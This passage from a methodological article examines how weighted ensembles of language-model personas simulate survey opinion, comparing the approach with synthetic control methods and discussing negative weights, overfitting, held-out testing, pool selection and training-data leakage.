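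Joint figures come from individual survey records or published cross-tabulations, so the method needs more human data than P2P does. It also needs personas whose answers are linked in the same way as people's, and Bang and colleagues found that personas' opinions are linked too strongly. Joint answers remove the ambiguity between mixtures, but a response gap like this can still lead to the wrong mixture. Suppose 35% of the centrist persona's simulated answers are yes to both questions, compared with 25% among real centrists. In a population that is half centrist and half partisan, 37.5% of people say yes to both. To match that figure, the fitting procedure gives the centrist persona a weight of 0.83, and the ensemble predicts 70% support for compromise when the truth is 50%.

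### Americans standing in for Hong Kong

Wang and colleagues ran a fairly literal test of averaging the wrong people. P2P had done worse on the World Values Survey for Hong Kong than for the United States. To find out why, they kept the personas generated for the American survey and refitted only their weights to answers from Hong Kong. The reweighted American personas gave a lower overall error than the personas generated for Hong Kong.

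The two populations often answer alike, with a correlation of 0.85 between the shares of Americans and Hong Kong residents choosing each answer option. Wang and colleagues attribute the American pool's success to its greater variety. But its error was larger on questions where the two populations' real answers differed more, and its predictions leaned towards the American answer. On the questions with the largest differences, the Hong Kong personas did better, though they also leaned towards the American answer, to a lesser degree.

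Wang and colleagues take the growing error as a sign of what Gemini 2.0 Flash can't represent. In their theory, this means that Hong Kong's answers lie partly outside the convex hull. That is plausible, but interpolation bias would also produce errors when the hull is wide enough and the weights are wrong. A poor fit on the calibration questions with convex weights suggests that the population lies outside the hull, while a good fit followed by a bad prediction suggests interpolation bias.

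### Negative weights

Negative weights can sometimes match a population that lies outside the hull. Suppose 90% of people answer yes to a calibration question, while the model's rate of yes answers is 80% as persona A and 60% as persona B. No convex mixture of the two can exceed 80%, but weights of 1.5 on A and −0.5 on B give 1.5 × 80% − 0.5 × 60% = 90%.

This extends the difference between A and B beyond A, which is useful if the model consistently makes people sound more moderate than they are. If A says yes to a target question 70% of the time and B 40%, the ensemble would predict 85%, which could well be closer to the truth than either persona's rate.

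Negative weights can produce impossible predictions. If persona A says yes 90% of the time and persona B 40%, weights of 1.5 on A and −0.5 on B predict that 115% of the population will say yes. Convex weights can never give an impossible percentage. Negative weights also magnify random errors. If the personas' errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the ensemble's error is Σwᵢ² times that of a single persona. This multiplier is at most 1 for convex weights, but here it is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5. Negative weights also don't remove an error that all personas share, because the weights still sum to one.

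Wang and colleagues assume convex weights in their theory, but their regression requires only that the weights sum to one, so weights can be negative. The regression also includes an L1 penalty, which is meant to keep the ensemble small. If no weight is negative, the absolute values it penalises always sum to one, so the penalty is the same for every possible ensemble. If some weights are negative, the sum is 1 + 2N, where N is the total size of the negative weights. The penalty therefore reduces the use of negative weights but does not otherwise affect how the weight is spread.

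P2P's penalty can therefore select personas only if the regression permits negative weights. Otherwise, choosing α by cross-validation, as P2P does, would have no effect. Wang and colleagues do not state how many of the 58 personas selected in their example run had negative weights. A small ensemble is not evidence of negative weights, because convex weights often leave most donors at zero even without a penalty, as they did for 33 of the 38 states in the California study.

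In the centrist example, negative weights would make the ambiguity worse. A weight of 1.5 on the centrist and −0.25 on each kind of partisan also fits the calibration questions perfectly, but it predicts that 110% of people want compromise. The L1 penalty rules out that solution, but it doesn't narrow the range of predictions from 20% to 80%.

Economists also use methods of this kind, and Spruk describes two. Hollingsworth and Wing fit donor weights by lasso, with an intercept and no restriction on signs. Ben-Michael and colleagues correct an imperfect fit with an outcome model and permit negative weights. P2P's regression is closer to these methods than to the original synthetic control. A researcher who uses it should report the total negative weight, which shows how far the ensemble is extrapolating.

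### Answers that no persona gives

Weighting can't produce an answer that no persona in the pool gives, even if some weights are negative. If no persona ever chooses "strongly disagree", the ensemble's estimate for that option is a weighted sum of zeros, so it is also zero.

This is separate from a loss of variety that Curth and colleagues describe in synthetic control. Averaging several donors cancels some of their independent noise, so a synthetic patient's outcome varies less than a real patient's. With four equally weighted donors, the synthetic outcome has a quarter of the variance. Persona ensembles avoid this when they average the shares choosing each option. If one persona answers 1 and another answers 5, averaging shares gives a population split between 1 and 5, whereas averaging ratings gives a single 3. But averaging shares can preserve only the variety the personas already have.

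Suppose that a quarter of people answer 1 on a five-point scale, half answer 3 and a quarter answer 5. The mean is 3 and the variance is 2. If the personas only ever answer 2, 3 or 4, the convex mixture with the right mean and the highest variance is half 2s and half 4s, and its variance is only 1. Negative weights can match the human variance by giving a weight of 1 to personas who answer 2, 1 to those who answer 4, and −1 to those who answer 3. This gives the correct mean and variance, but it implies that −100% of people answer 3, which is impossible.

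In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe running into this limit while preparing training data for Chiron, a language model meant to predict human behaviour. They wanted artificial respondents for 63 psychology and management experiments whose published reports gave only summary statistics. They pooled answers from several language models and reweighted the pool to match the human statistics as closely as possible. Extreme answers were often missing from the pool, and reweighting alone could not reproduce the human variance.

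So for each experimental condition, they worked out how many respondents should receive each possible score to match the human mean and standard deviation, then changed as few individual answers as they could to produce those scores. A final search adjusted the conditions together to reproduce the differences between them. The edited respondents matched the human statistics almost perfectly, but the editing was designed to produce that match, so it is not evidence of predictive power.

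The better evidence comes from 15 other experiments, which Ye and colleagues kept out of training. Chiron's normalised error on their response distributions was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for four other models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one of those experiments, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each produced scores with no variation in a pair of conditions, so newer models have this problem too. Chiron's training also included a lot of data on individuals, and Ye and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the edited answers. Still, their result suggests that a model can learn to give a more human range of answers, which no weighting of the original pool could have produced.

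## Does a good fit on known questions carry over to new ones?

An ensemble can match the calibration questions by luck. If the pool is large enough, some combination of personas will happen to give the right answers to those questions, and the fitting procedure will find it. The weights are then overfitted to accidents in the calibration data that won't recur in the target question.

### How a large pool fits noise

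Pickett and colleagues describe an extreme case from synthetic control, with only one year of data before the policy. The treated state's outcome has a mean of 1 and each donor's has a mean of 0, all with a standard deviation of 1. If there are enough donors, some mixture will match the treated state exactly, because a few donors had an unusually high year by chance. In later years, the mixture's expected outcome falls back to 0 while the treated state's stays at 1, so a policy that did nothing appears to have an effect of 1.

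A longer pre-period makes such luck rarer. A mixture can average 1 over the whole period only if at least one donor averages 1 or more. With 38 donors, as in the California study, the chance of having such a donor is 99.9% over one year, 58% over four years and 5% over nine. With 300 donors, the chance over nine years is 33%.

So no fixed number of years is always enough. If the noise were twice as large, the pre-period would have to be four times as long to give the same protection. Under the factor model, Abadie and colleagues' limit on the error similarly depends on the length of the pre-period relative to the size of the noise.

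### When the fit is imperfect

In practice, the fit is often imperfect. Ferman and Pinto (2021), in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit*, studied this case by keeping the factor model, fixing the number of donors and letting the pre-period grow without limit. If some mixture of donors has the right traits, one might expect the weights to settle on it eventually. In general they don't. With a single unmeasured trait, the weights settle on the mixture that minimises

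(c₁ − Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ)² + Ω(μ₁ − Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ)² + σ²(1 + Σⱼ wⱼ²)

Here cⱼ is the permanent level of unit *j*'s outcome, μⱼ is its trait, Ω is how much the trait's effect varies over time, and σ² is the noise variance. The first two terms are smallest when the mixture has the right level and trait. The last is smallest when the weight is spread evenly, because averaging many donors cancels their noise.

Suppose the target and donor A both have a trait of 1, and donor B has a trait of 0. All the levels are equal, and Ω and σ² are both 1. Putting all the weight on A would match the target's trait, but the formula is smallest with two thirds on A and one third on B. More years of data would not change that. These weights bias the estimate if the trait has an unusually strong or weak effect after the policy.

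With a noise variance of 0.1, A would get 92% of the weight. The bias is therefore small when the noise is small, which is also when a close fit over a long period is most likely. So Ferman and Pinto's result is compatible with the earlier theory, which assumed a close fit.

They recommend considering a demeaned version of the method. The researcher subtracts each unit's pre-period average before fitting the weights, then adds the target's average back to the prediction. This removes the first term of the formula, so a permanent difference in level no longer causes bias. Difference-in-differences, a standard method, makes the same subtraction but weights all donors equally. The demeaned method is at least as accurate in the long run if the time effects and noise behave the same way after the policy as before.

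Demeaning does not correct the error in the trait. Its drawbacks are that it lets the prediction fall outside the donors' range and discards information about levels, which is useful when units with similar levels also have similar traits.

Persona ensembles rarely fit their calibration questions exactly, so the case of imperfect fit is the relevant one for them. Researchers can reduce part of the noise by putting each question to each persona many times, whereas economists cannot rerun a past year. In P2P, each persona answers each question only once. Repetition won't remove a persona's consistent quirks on particular questions, however.

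More data can even make the estimates worse. Ferman and Pinto point out that adding early years increases the bias if the units' traits were different then. Similarly, adding calibration questions on subjects far from the target question could move the weights away from the mixture that suits it.

### Coincidences that last

In some economic series, each year's shock adds permanently to the last. Liu and Xu (2026), in *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method*, explain that two unrelated series of this kind can move together by chance, and that a longer record does not remove the coincidence. Synthetic control may then favour donors that only happened to drift in the same direction as the target, even with convex weights. Liu and Xu model and forecast part of the target's drift separately, and use prediction tests on later pre-period years to decide how much to leave to the donors.

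Survey questions have no time order, but they often come in blocks with the same wording and answer scale. A persona that usually picks "somewhat agree" may match the public on twenty such questions, but those matches are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

### Is a closer fit a better sign?

Pickett and colleagues tested whether estimates are more accurate when the pre-period fit is closer. They simulated data modelled on American states, with the share of people working part-time as the outcome, and added an effect of known size in Alaska. Each data set covered 50 years before the policy and 50 after. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of eight scenarios and compared nine versions of four methods, some of which allow extrapolation beyond the donors.

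Pre-period fit was a poor guide to the size of the final error. In one scenario, the rank correlation between pre-period mismatch and final error size was 0.45 for standard synthetic control with covariates (measured characteristics other than past outcomes) and 0.04 for a related regression-based method. Many of the other correlations were close to zero, and some were negative.

They also looked at what happens if a researcher tries all nine versions and keeps the one with the closest fit. The most common result was that this version also had the smallest error of the nine, but the third most common was that it had the largest. The version with the second-closest fit had the smallest error more often than the closest-fitting version did, and the largest error much less often.

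The results on covariates were similar. Standard synthetic control fitted the pre-period better without covariates 36% of the time. Leaving them out in those cases reduced the error only slightly, while including them in the other cases reduced it substantially. Pickett and colleagues therefore recommend including relevant covariates even if the fit gets worse.

These simulations compare methods on data resembling one real case, so they can't show how often a persona ensemble would give misleading results. They do suggest that a bad fit is a reason to stop, and that held-out error is a better basis than fit for choosing a pool, prompt or penalty, even when the fit is nearly perfect.

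### An arbitrary choice that changes the weights

The weights can also depend on how a researcher codes categories. In a regression with three education groups, researchers usually leave one group out, since its share follows from the other two. The choice of group doesn't affect the regression's predictions, but it does change the coefficients. Some versions of synthetic control use the squares of those coefficients to decide how much each characteristic should count in the matching.

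Pickett and colleagues give an example in which three groups have average outcomes of 10, 1 and −5, and another characteristic has a coefficient of 10. That characteristic accounts for 25%, 28% or 46% of the total importance, depending on which group the researcher omits.

The simulations by Pickett and colleagues had 60 possible combinations of omitted groups. In the scenario most sensitive to which groups were omitted, the standard deviation of the estimates across the 60 combinations was 55% of the outcome's own standard deviation when the importance came straight from the regression, and 35% when a further optimisation step adjusted the importance. The researchers recommend methods that do not depend on which groups are omitted or, failing that, including every group.

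Answer options raise the same problem for personas. Suppose an ensemble overstates "agree" by 10 points, understates "disagree" by 10 and gets "unsure" right. The sum of squared errors over all three options is 200. Dropping "unsure" leaves it at 200, but dropping "agree" reduces it to 100. Dropping an option would therefore change which weights fit best. P2P avoids this by keeping every option.

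### How much information a survey contains

Keeping a row for every answer option makes a survey look more informative than it is. The trust-in-science survey that Wang and colleagues used has 517 such rows but only 129 questions. The shares within each question sum to one, so one row per question is redundant and only 388 can vary freely. Roughly 330 of those are available for choosing weights on 300 personas, so an unpenalised regression could fit them all almost exactly.

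P2P's penalty seems to limit overfitting to individual questions, though some remains. In one set of runs on this survey with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the typical error was 7 percentage points on the questions used for fitting and 10 on the test questions. The test error did not rise steadily as the researchers enlarged the pool from 110 personas to 450. The elastic net, which kept more personas than the lasso, fitted more closely and also predicted slightly better.

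The harder problem is that the test questions resemble the fitting questions. Suppose a survey has three questions about how much people trust doctors, dietitians and environmental scientists, worded identically except for the profession. A random split will often put one of the three in the test set and the other two in the fitting set. Accurate predictions then show only that the weights carry over to a very similar question. The OpinionQA test of SYN-DIGITS had the same weakness, because it predicted each question from all the others.

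In Wang and colleagues' simulation with an artificial population of GPT-4o personas, answers overlapped so much that 13 option rows explained 98% of the variation in the held-out answers. Real people's answers vary along more dimensions, so 13 rows from a real survey would explain much less.

### A change of topic

Wang and colleagues also ran a more demanding test on the World Values Survey, again using Gemini 2.0 Flash. They fitted the weights to questions about general attitudes, religion and ethics, then predicted answers about political interest and political culture.

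| P2P (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | United States | Great Britain | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, random split | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Mean squared error, new topic | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Typical miss, random split | 12 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| Typical miss, new topic | 15 points | 16 points | 17 points |

The squared error rose by about 45% for the United States, 77% for Britain and 17% for Hong Kong. The share of questions on which P2P identified the most popular answer fell from 65% to 49% in Britain and from 58% to 48% in Hong Kong.

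The change of topic may not explain all of this, because the two tests used different questions and the political ones may be harder to predict. A shortage of data is probably not the cause, since the random splits used 172 to 185 questions in total for each place, and the new-topic test used about that many for fitting alone.

Wang and colleagues compared these results with those of Cao and colleagues, who had fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct to predict answer distributions directly. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical distributions, the fine-tuned model scored 0.78 on the political questions, while P2P scored 0.75 for the United States, 0.74 for Britain and 0.71 for Hong Kong. P2P identified the most popular answer more often, 63% of the time for the United States, 49% for Britain and 48% for Hong Kong, compared with 43% for the fine-tuned model.

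The fine-tuned model's scores come from a test covering 46 countries, so the two methods were not predicting the same populations. Each P2P ensemble used less than 3% as much training data as the fine-tuned model, as Wang and colleagues stress, but it covers only one place. The fine-tuned model's training set averages about 183 entries for each of its 46 countries, almost the same as P2P's.

P2P was not compared with the fixed distribution that did surprisingly well in the SYN-DIGITS experiments, which would have been a more useful baseline. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of P2P's accuracy on the new topic comes from its personas.

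### New rules for old games

Economic games allow a related test, because researchers can change the rules and see whether weights fitted to the old ones still help. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, used three families of games:

- In public-goods games, players decide how much to pay into a pot that benefits the whole group.
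- In bargaining games, three players trade chips whose values are private.
- In money-request games, two players each ask for a sum and can earn a bonus, for example by asking for exactly one less than the other player.

GPT-5-mini played these games using personas from three general-purpose collections: Nemotron, Twin-2K-500, and a set of backstories based on respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES). For each family, Na and colleagues sorted the outcomes of the earlier games into four ranges and compared how often people and personas landed in each. If 40% of human outcomes but only 20% of simulated ones fell in a range, simulated outcomes there got a weight of about 2. They then applied these weights to simulations of games with new rules. The weights apply to outcomes, not personas, so the study tests a method that is similar to a weighted persona ensemble but not the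 same.

The table gives the distance between the simulated and human distributions of outcomes in the new games, before and after weighting. Lower is better, and the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Game family (GPT-5-mini) | Nemotron | Twin-2K-500 | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 0.261 → 0.257 | 0.227 → 0.227 | 0.273 → 0.265 |
| Bargaining | 0.308 → 0.269 | 0.333 → 0.321 | 0.316 → 0.300 |
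| Money request | 0.127 → 0.089 | 0.129 → 0.097 | 0.165 → 0.107 |

Weighting clearly helped only in the money-request games, where it cut the distance by 25% to 35%. In bargaining, the distance fell by 4% to 13%, but these estimates were uncertain enough that weighting may have had no effect. Weighting barely changed the distance in the public-goods games, although there was much room for improvement. Before weighting, two of the three collections had a larger distance there than an uninformed guess, which had a distance of 0.258.

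One plausible reason is how closely the new games resembled the old ones. Na and colleagues fitted separate weights for each of the 11 bonus rules in the money-request games, and the new games used the same 11 rules with different payoffs. The new bargaining games had four types of chip, while the earlier ones had two or three.

The main part of the study supports the same conclusion. There, Na and colleagues chose which facts about earlier players' behaviour to put in the personas, rather than changing weights. The best single fact for public-goods games was how sharply a player cut contributions after others behaved badly. On a scale where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is the match expected from another human sample, personas with this fact scored 65.5 in new public-goods games, compared with −1 for no persona. But the best persona from the money-request games scored −68 when used to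 simulate public-goods games.

Adding a second fact improved the match in the earlier games of every family. In the new games, the score in all three families was lower with two facts than with one, though the differences were within the margin of error. This pattern is consistent with mild overfitting.

The money-request results also show how a pooled score can hide errors. The best persona brought the overall mix of requests under each bonus rule closer to the human mix. Within individual games, however, its requests were further from the human ones than requests made with no persona (an average distance of 0.319 compared with 0.271). Requests that fit the overall mix often came in the wrong games. Similarly, a persona ensemble could predict the right number of lopsided survey results but assign them to the wrong questions.

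### Limits on the weights

Na and colleagues put two limits on their weights to guard against overfitting. No initial weight could be below 0.25 or above 4, and the *effective sample size* had to be at least half the number of observations. The effective sample size is

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would average out noise as well as the weighted ones do. A hundred personas with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one of them has half the total weight and the others share the rest equally, it is about 4. Synthetic California's five states have an effective sample size of 4.2.

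Such limits curb overfitting because fitting noise usually requires giving a lot of weight to the few personas that happened to be right. The quirks of those personas then strongly affect the prediction on a new question. Suppose each persona answers yes or no independently and with equal probability. The random error in the ensemble's weighted share of yes votes is then typically 10 percentage points with an effective sample size of 25, and 5 points with 100. Personas from one language model share many errors, so spreading the weight reduces error by less than this.

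The penalty on squared weights in SYN-DIGITS also pushes the effective sample size up, because when the weights sum to one, the sum of their squares is one divided by the effective sample size. P2P's penalty tends to produce small ensembles instead. The 58 personas it kept in the example run have an effective sample size of at most 58, and possibly much lower.

Limits that prevent overfitting can also prevent the ensemble from correcting a real error. In Suchecki and Florès's pool of 14,000 personas, only about 14 have no interest in politics, compared with 20% of real respondents. To match that 20%, each of those personas would need about 200 times an equal share of the weight. If no persona could have more than four times an equal share, the ensemble could put at most 0.4% on that answer. The better remedy here is to add more such personas to the pool.

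### New models and new wording

Fitted weights also depend on the language model and prompt that produced the personas' answers. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether patterns in persona answers hold when the model or prompt changes, though it does not study persona weights.

Researchers changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how far this shifted a model's choice between two answers. They tested 57 attributes on seven pairs of open models, each pair being one model before and after a later stage of training. For each pair, they fitted multipliers describing how much the later training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect in each type of task.

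In six of the seven model pairs, multipliers fitted on 181 questions predicted the effects on 45 new ones better than a single multiplier for all attributes did, although the improvement was statistically significant in only two pairs. But multipliers borrowed from another pair, with only their overall size adjusted, did worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases.

Rewording the prompt also made the old multipliers less useful. In all six pairs that Zhou and colleagues tested, multipliers refitted after the change predicted better than rescaled old ones. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt did less harm, and the old multipliers still beat a single multiplier in four of the six pairs.

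The multipliers before and after rewording had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, so comparing the old and new patterns by eye would not have revealed the problem. The correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 when Zhou and colleagues removed the average that all attributes shared.

The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the best current ones, and larger models may be more stable. Still, persona weights also depend on how a model's answers change with the persona, so it would be prudent to refit them, or at least recheck the held-out error, whenever the model or the wording of the prompt changes. A full refit may not be necessary. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a penalised update based on 64 questions per attribute typically predicted better than reusing the old multipliers.

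### Splits that would settle the matter

Holding out whole topics would show whether an ensemble works on questions unlike those it was fitted to, which a random split can't do. To separate the effect of a new topic from the difficulty of its questions, a researcher could predict the same political questions twice, once with other political questions in the calibration set and once without, keeping the size of the set the same. Repeating this for each topic would show where transfer fails. Researchers should also use held-out topics to choose the strength of the penalty, because a penalty tuned on similar questions may be too weak for less similar ones.

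Another test is to hold out whole surveys. P2P fits a separate ensemble to each of 14 waves of the Pew panel and tests it on that wave. Fitting one ensemble to 13 waves and predicting the fourteenth would be much closer to how a researcher with a new questionnaire would use it. Fitting to the Pew panel and predicting the World Values Survey would be even harder, because the question style and the sample would also change.

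Anyone who wants to predict future opinion should also split the surveys by date, fitting the weights only to those from before a cutoff and testing them on later ones. The later surveys should also postdate the model's training data, which might otherwise include their results. In each of these tests, the ensemble should have to beat a fixed distribution fitted to the same calibration questions and, for repeated questions, the previous survey's answer as well.

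## Which personas belong in the pool?

Weights can only combine the personas in the pool, so the choice of candidates limits what any fitting procedure can achieve. Econometricians advise keeping the pool small and similar to the target, which guards against a different failure than P2P's policy of making the pool as varied as the budget allows.

### Similar donors or varied ones

Abadie explains his advice with a study of German reunification, which estimated how rich West Germany would have been if it had not merged with the East in 1990. The donor pool was 16 industrialised countries. Synthetic West Germany was 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands.

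As in the California study, the pool should exclude units that go through a similar event. It should also exclude units that suffer a large shock of their own, unless that shock would have affected the target too. If a banking crisis had cut Austrian incomes by 5% in 1995, it would have cut synthetic West Germany's by about 2%. Abadie also wants donors whose characteristics are close to the target's, because averaging very different countries risks interpolation bias. He calls including units that the researcher already considers unsuitable "a recipe for bias". Adding donors just to improve the fit is also risky, because a larger pool makes it easier to get a good match by chance. However, he notes a result by Ferman that a large pool can help when the pre-period is also very long.

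Some econometricians are less strict. Greathouse, Bayani and Coupet (2023) warn in *Splash! Robustifying Donor Pools for Policy Studies* that picking donors by expert judgement can bias the estimate. In the blog post *Synthetic Controls Do Not Care What Your Donors Are*, Greathouse (2025) defends richer pools that mix different kinds of donors.

Wang and colleagues worry more about leaving out an opinion that many people hold, because no weights can then reproduce the population's answers. Abadie worries about a mixture that fits for the wrong reasons, which is harder to notice. A missing opinion usually produces a poor fit if some calibration question touches on it, but unsuitable personas can make the fit look better.

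The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because the members of a population differ. Each persona should resemble some of those members, and a pool of personas that all resembled the average member would be useless for a divided electorate. The closest equivalent of Abadie's rule would be to exclude personas whose answers resemble no one's in the population, however much variety they add.

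### Three simulations

Wang and colleagues tested their preference for variety in three simulations based on the trust-in-science survey. They had GPT-4o answer the survey as each of 300 personas. Then they picked some to be the "true" population, gave them random weights, and checked whether P2P's regression could recover this weighted mix from the totals.

In the first simulation, the true personas made up 30% of the pool. The regression identified them well when it had about 2.4 question-option pairs per candidate. With 0.6, it often chose similar personas instead, but its predictions were only slightly worse. The second simulation removed the true personas from the pool, and substitutes from the same batch still predicted the held-out answers almost perfectly.

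The third simulation varied the pool's entropy. Wang and colleagues sorted the personas by how varied the answers were within each subject area, drew 30 true personas from a low, middle or high group, and tried pools of 30 substitutes with steadily rising entropy. Predictions were poor when the pool had about half the entropy of the true population, improved until the two were about equal, then got very slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that extra variety may add patterns that match the totals by coincidence, and they advise against relying on entropy alone. If individual human answers are available, they propose using the entropy of those answers to guide the choice of pool.

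In all three simulations, the population and the pool both came from GPT-4o, so there was no response gap. Wang and colleagues chose this design to test the regression separately from the question of whether the model could express people's views. But even the excess variety in the third simulation was limited to the kinds of answers GPT-4o gives, so the simulations can't show how much a persona harms the results when it answers like no real person.

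Entropy cannot detect such personas either. Three hundred personas that answered at random would have nearly maximum entropy on every question. The pool of partisans in the earlier example also had maximum entropy on both calibration questions, yet its estimate of support for compromise was off by 60 points.

### Does variety explain P2P's results?

P2P's lead over its two rivals could come from its more varied pool or from its access to the training questions. Neither rival had that access, so comparing them with each other gives a cleaner test of variety. The two rivals differed in both entropy and error in ten of the 14 Pew waves, and the more varied pool had the lower error in only four of those ten. Many of the differences are small, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that entropy alone doesn't explain P2P's lead.

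Variety in the descriptions helped even less, since two personas can sound very different and still give the same answers. For the trust-in-science survey, Wang and colleagues enlarged each rival pool to 1,000 personas, grouped them by the similarity of their descriptions, and kept one from each of 300 groups. The error was about the same for the topic-only pool and slightly higher for the census pool.

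Wang and colleagues also varied the size of P2P's own pool from 110 to 450 personas on this survey, and concluded that the gains level off at about 210. The average error was 0.0145 for the three pools smaller than that and 0.0108 for the seven others. But the individual results vary unevenly with pool size. The pool of 370 had an error of 0.0140, close to the 0.0144 for the pool of 110, and the pool of 410 had the lowest error, 0.0080. With only three runs at each size, the test gives little reason to use more than about 210 personas, but it doesn't show precisely where the gains level off.

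The choice of language model mattered more. These are the results for the same survey with 300 personas:

| Model | Entropy of the pool | Mean squared error | Typical miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.0090 | 9 points | $3.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 0.0104 | 10 points | $0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 0.0149 | 12 points | $1.02 |
| Qwen, run locally | 0.19 | 0.0204 | 14 points | no API fee |
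| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.40 | 0.0226 | 15 points | $0.93 |

The difference between the top two is well within the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues think the smaller models do worse because they can express fewer views. That fits most of the table, but GPT-4.1-nano had twice the entropy of Qwen and predicted no better. Its personas disagreed more, but apparently not in the ways that people do. All five models are now old, and the test doesn't show whether current ones would do better.

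The Hong Kong analysis described earlier is the most direct test of whether similarity or variety matters more. The reweighted American personas did better overall, while the personas written for Hong Kong did better where the two populations differ most. Wang and colleagues attribute the American pool's better overall result to its greater variety. This explanation is weak because the American pool's entropy was 0.57 and the Hong Kong pool's was 0.55, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

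Abadie's advice looks better on questions where an American is a poor substitute for someone from Hong Kong, which is where it should matter. A researcher who cares about these questions should want local personas in the pool even if they raise the average error. One compromise is to put both sets of personas in one pool and use the regression to weight them.

### Donors touched by the event

Synthetic control goes wrong if the event also affects the donors. Nevada made up 23.4% of synthetic California. Suppose Californians had started driving to Nevada to avoid the new cigarette tax, raising Nevada's sales by 10 packs per person. Synthetic California's sales would then have been 2.3 packs too high, and the study would have overstated the law's effect by the same amount. Dropping neighbours avoids the problem, but Abadie points out that neighbours also share regional shocks with the target,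 which makes them valuable donors.

When there are too many donors to judge one by one, a researcher can screen them statistically. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee (2024), in *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models*, do this by forecasting each donor. After putting all the donors on the same scale, they use only data from before the event to fit

x̂ᵢₜ = aᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ xⱼ,ₜ₋₁

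Here x̂ᵢₜ is the forecast for donor *i* at time *t*, and the terms on the right are the values of all the donors one period earlier. The next step is to forecast the donor's first value after the event. If the real value falls outside a chosen range, such as the one that should contain it 80% of the time, the donor is dropped.

The method assumes that a missed forecast means the event affected the donor, but another change at the same moment, such as a national tax, could also cause a miss. Even if nothing changed, an 80% range would exclude about a fifth of unaffected donors by chance, or seven or eight of the 38 in the California study. Losing an unaffected donor does no harm as long as the remaining ones still reflect all the shared influences on the target, but keeping an affected donor biases the estimate. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee derive limits on the bias from both kinds of mistake.

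No event affects a persona between the calibration questions and the target question. But the language model behind the personas can contaminate them, either through a fault they all share or through survey results in its training data.

### Faults that every persona shares

Neither screening personas one by one nor giving them convex weights can remove a fault that all of them share. A common fault is too little variety in their answers. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of simulating answers to 27 questions from the World Values Survey. On every question, both methods gave less varied answers than people did. On whether it is justifiable to dodge a fare on public transport, the standard deviation was 1.66 among people, 0.38 with one method and 0.12 with the other.

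In a test on Taiwanese political survey data, *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that conventional models trained on human answers also gave too little variety, even less than the language models did.

Using several language models in one pool would help with faults that differ between models. It would not help much with political lean if the results in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) are typical. Li, Chen and colleagues had six open models write personas and had each model answer as the personas written by the others. The same kind of bias appeared across the combinations of persona writer and answering model.

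Rewording the questions can reduce some shared faults, such as the tendency to give socially acceptable answers. But *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) cautions that a closer match to human totals may only mean that the new wording pushed answers towards a plausible target, without improving how the model represents the groups it simulates.

### Survey results in the training data

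A held-out test requires keeping the answers out of both the regression and the language model's training data. OpinionQA, the source of P2P's Pew questions, became public in 2023, well before Gemini 2.0 Flash came out, and news reports had covered many of the results even earlier.

A persona usually gives one answer at a time, so a model can't simply reproduce the statistic that 62% of Americans support a policy. It can more easily use published breakdowns by group. If its training data includes a poll showing that most Democrats support a policy and most Republicans oppose it, its Democratic and Republican personas can answer accordingly. The ensemble would then do well on questions with published breakdowns and worse on new ones.

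The best evidence that this matters comes from other kinds of test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that models scored lower on MMLU, a widely used exam of academic knowledge, when its questions were reworded. The drop was largest in subjects whose questions were most often available online. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a review of research on language models, describes experiments in which altered copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as exact ones. It also cites a steep fall in GPT-4's performance on harder competition problems published after its training data ended. Exam questions have right answers, though, so these results may exaggerate the problem for opinion surveys. The digital twins described earlier are a closer case, since they reproduced a famous default effect but not a new one.

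On the other side, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests what models know about the distribution of traits in real populations, found no sign that Llama 3 8B or Phi-4 had memorised exact questions and answers. That check would not detect a model that had learned the same results from a news article. But personas evidently don't always reproduce results that the model was trained on. Li and colleagues simulated the American presidential elections of 2016 and 2020, whose results were presumably in the training data, and the personas still voted too far to the left.

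Leakage is a reason to distrust a good held-out score on old questions, although the size of its effect in persona ensembles is unknown. A researcher could estimate it by comparing the ensemble's errors on surveys, matched by topic and question type, that were published before and after the model's training cutoff.

### How the writing of personas shifts the pool

Li and colleagues' main finding concerns the descriptions themselves. They compared four kinds of persona, each with more detail written by a language model than the one before:

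- The simplest has only age, sex, race and state, drawn from US census data without a language model.
- The next adds facts such as income and occupation, which the model picks from census categories.
- A richer version adds political views, personality and leisure interests.
- The last is a free-form life story.

The simplest personas came closest to the real results of the 2024 presidential election. With Llama 3.1 70B, votes moved further to the left as the model wrote more of the description, until personas with life stories gave every state to the Democrats. On other questions, more detailed personas more often preferred a greener but more expensive car, a liberal arts degree over one in science or engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There are no human answers to these questions for comparison, but the differences between kinds of persona show that the descriptions influenced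 the answers.

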